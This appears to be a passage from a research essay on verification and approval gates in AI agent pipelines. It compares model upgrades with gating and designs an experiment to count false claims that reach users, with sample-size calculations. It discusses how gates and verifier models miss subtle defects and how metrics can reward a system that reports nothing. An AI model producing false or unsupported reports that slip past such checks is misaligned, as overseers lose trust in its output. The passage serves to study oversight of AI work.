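The first factor depends on how often the executor produces defective work, which a better model reduces, and the second depends on the gate. Because the factors multiply, a model that cuts the first factor to a third of its value improves the reliability of the work that gets through exactly as much as a gate whose α / (1 − β) is one third.

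For illustration, suppose the two hallucination rates on OpenAI's launch page were the shares of defective work from an older and a newer executor. The first gate's error rates are close to those measured for TeamBench's model verifiers, and the second gate's come from tests of Bhardwaj and colleagues' programmed gates on new defects.

| Defective share of accepted work | No gate | α = 49.4%, β = 19% | α = 23.3%, β = 5.8% |
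|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, 12.2% defective | 12.2% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Newer model, 4.2% defective | 4.2% | 2.6% | 1.1% |

Adding the stronger gate leaves the lowest rate of hallucinated claims (3.3%), followed by upgrading the model (4.2%) and adding the weaker gate (7.8%). The rates come from unrelated tasks, so the method of calculation applies to a real pipeline but the percentages do not.

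Out of 100 submissions, the newer model without a gate delivers about 96 sound results to the user, while the older model with the stronger gate delivers about 83, because the gate can only withhold work. Retries would recover some of the difference but use more compute.

All of this assumes that changing the model doesn't change the gate's error rates, which may not be true. A newer model could make fewer of the careless mistakes that gates catch easily, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes would be subtle, raising α. If the verifier is also a model, an upgrade could improve it too and lower α. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

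### The missing experiment

Three studies address parts of this question, but none answers it. Proof-or-Stop varied the gate at almost equal token use, but tested only one model family. TeamBench varied both the models and the roles, but it measured passed tasks instead of false reports, and its teams used more compute than its single agents. The VReAct pilot compared checkers on one small model, and all of that model's failures were missing answers rather than false claims.

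A decisive experiment would test every model under every gate arrangement. Three models would be enough: a small one, a large one from the same generation, and a newer one from the small model's price tier. Comparing the small model with the large one would estimate the effect of size, and comparing it with the newer one would estimate the effect of training. Each model would run with no gate, with a verification gate, and with both verification and approval gates, for a total of nine conditions.

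The rest of the design has to avoid the problems in EviBound's experiment:

- **Equal records.** The harness logs every run in the same way in all nine cells, so a missing record never counts against a system that nobody asked to keep one.
- **Equal cost.** Every cell has the same budget per task. A system without gates can spend what the gates would have cost on longer reasoning or a second attempt. A separate pair of cells, with one model at low and high effort and no gate, would estimate the effect of reasoning itself.
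- **An outside verdict.** Auditors who don't know which system wrote a report compare its claims with the evidence, using criteria that they fixed beforehand and that no planner can loosen.
- **Two outcomes.** The researchers count the false or unsupported claims that reach the user, and also the sound results. Otherwise a system that reports nothing would win.

The number of tasks depends on the difference worth detecting. Suppose false claims reach the user in 10% of tasks in one cell and 5% in another. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each cell needs:

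*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *p*₁ = 0.10, *p*₂ = 0.05 and their average *p̄* = 0.075, this comes to about 435 tasks per cell, or roughly 3,900 runs for all nine cells. EviBound used eight tasks per system.

The 435 runs in each cell should each use a different task, because repeated runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together. If the researchers ran each task five times and the correlation between runs of the same task was 0.3, they would need 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many runs, or about 960 per cell.

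The most useful question is whether gates help less as models improve, but answering it requires a still larger sample. Detecting a five-point change in a gate's benefit between two models would take roughly twice as many tasks per cell, because the estimate depends on four noisy rates instead of two.

A builder choosing for a single pipeline can run a much smaller test if the differences are large. Distinguishing a 30% hallucination rate from a 5% rate takes only about 40 tasks per configuration. Testing the current model and its possible replacement, each with and without the gate, therefore takes about 160 runs and someone to check the reports.
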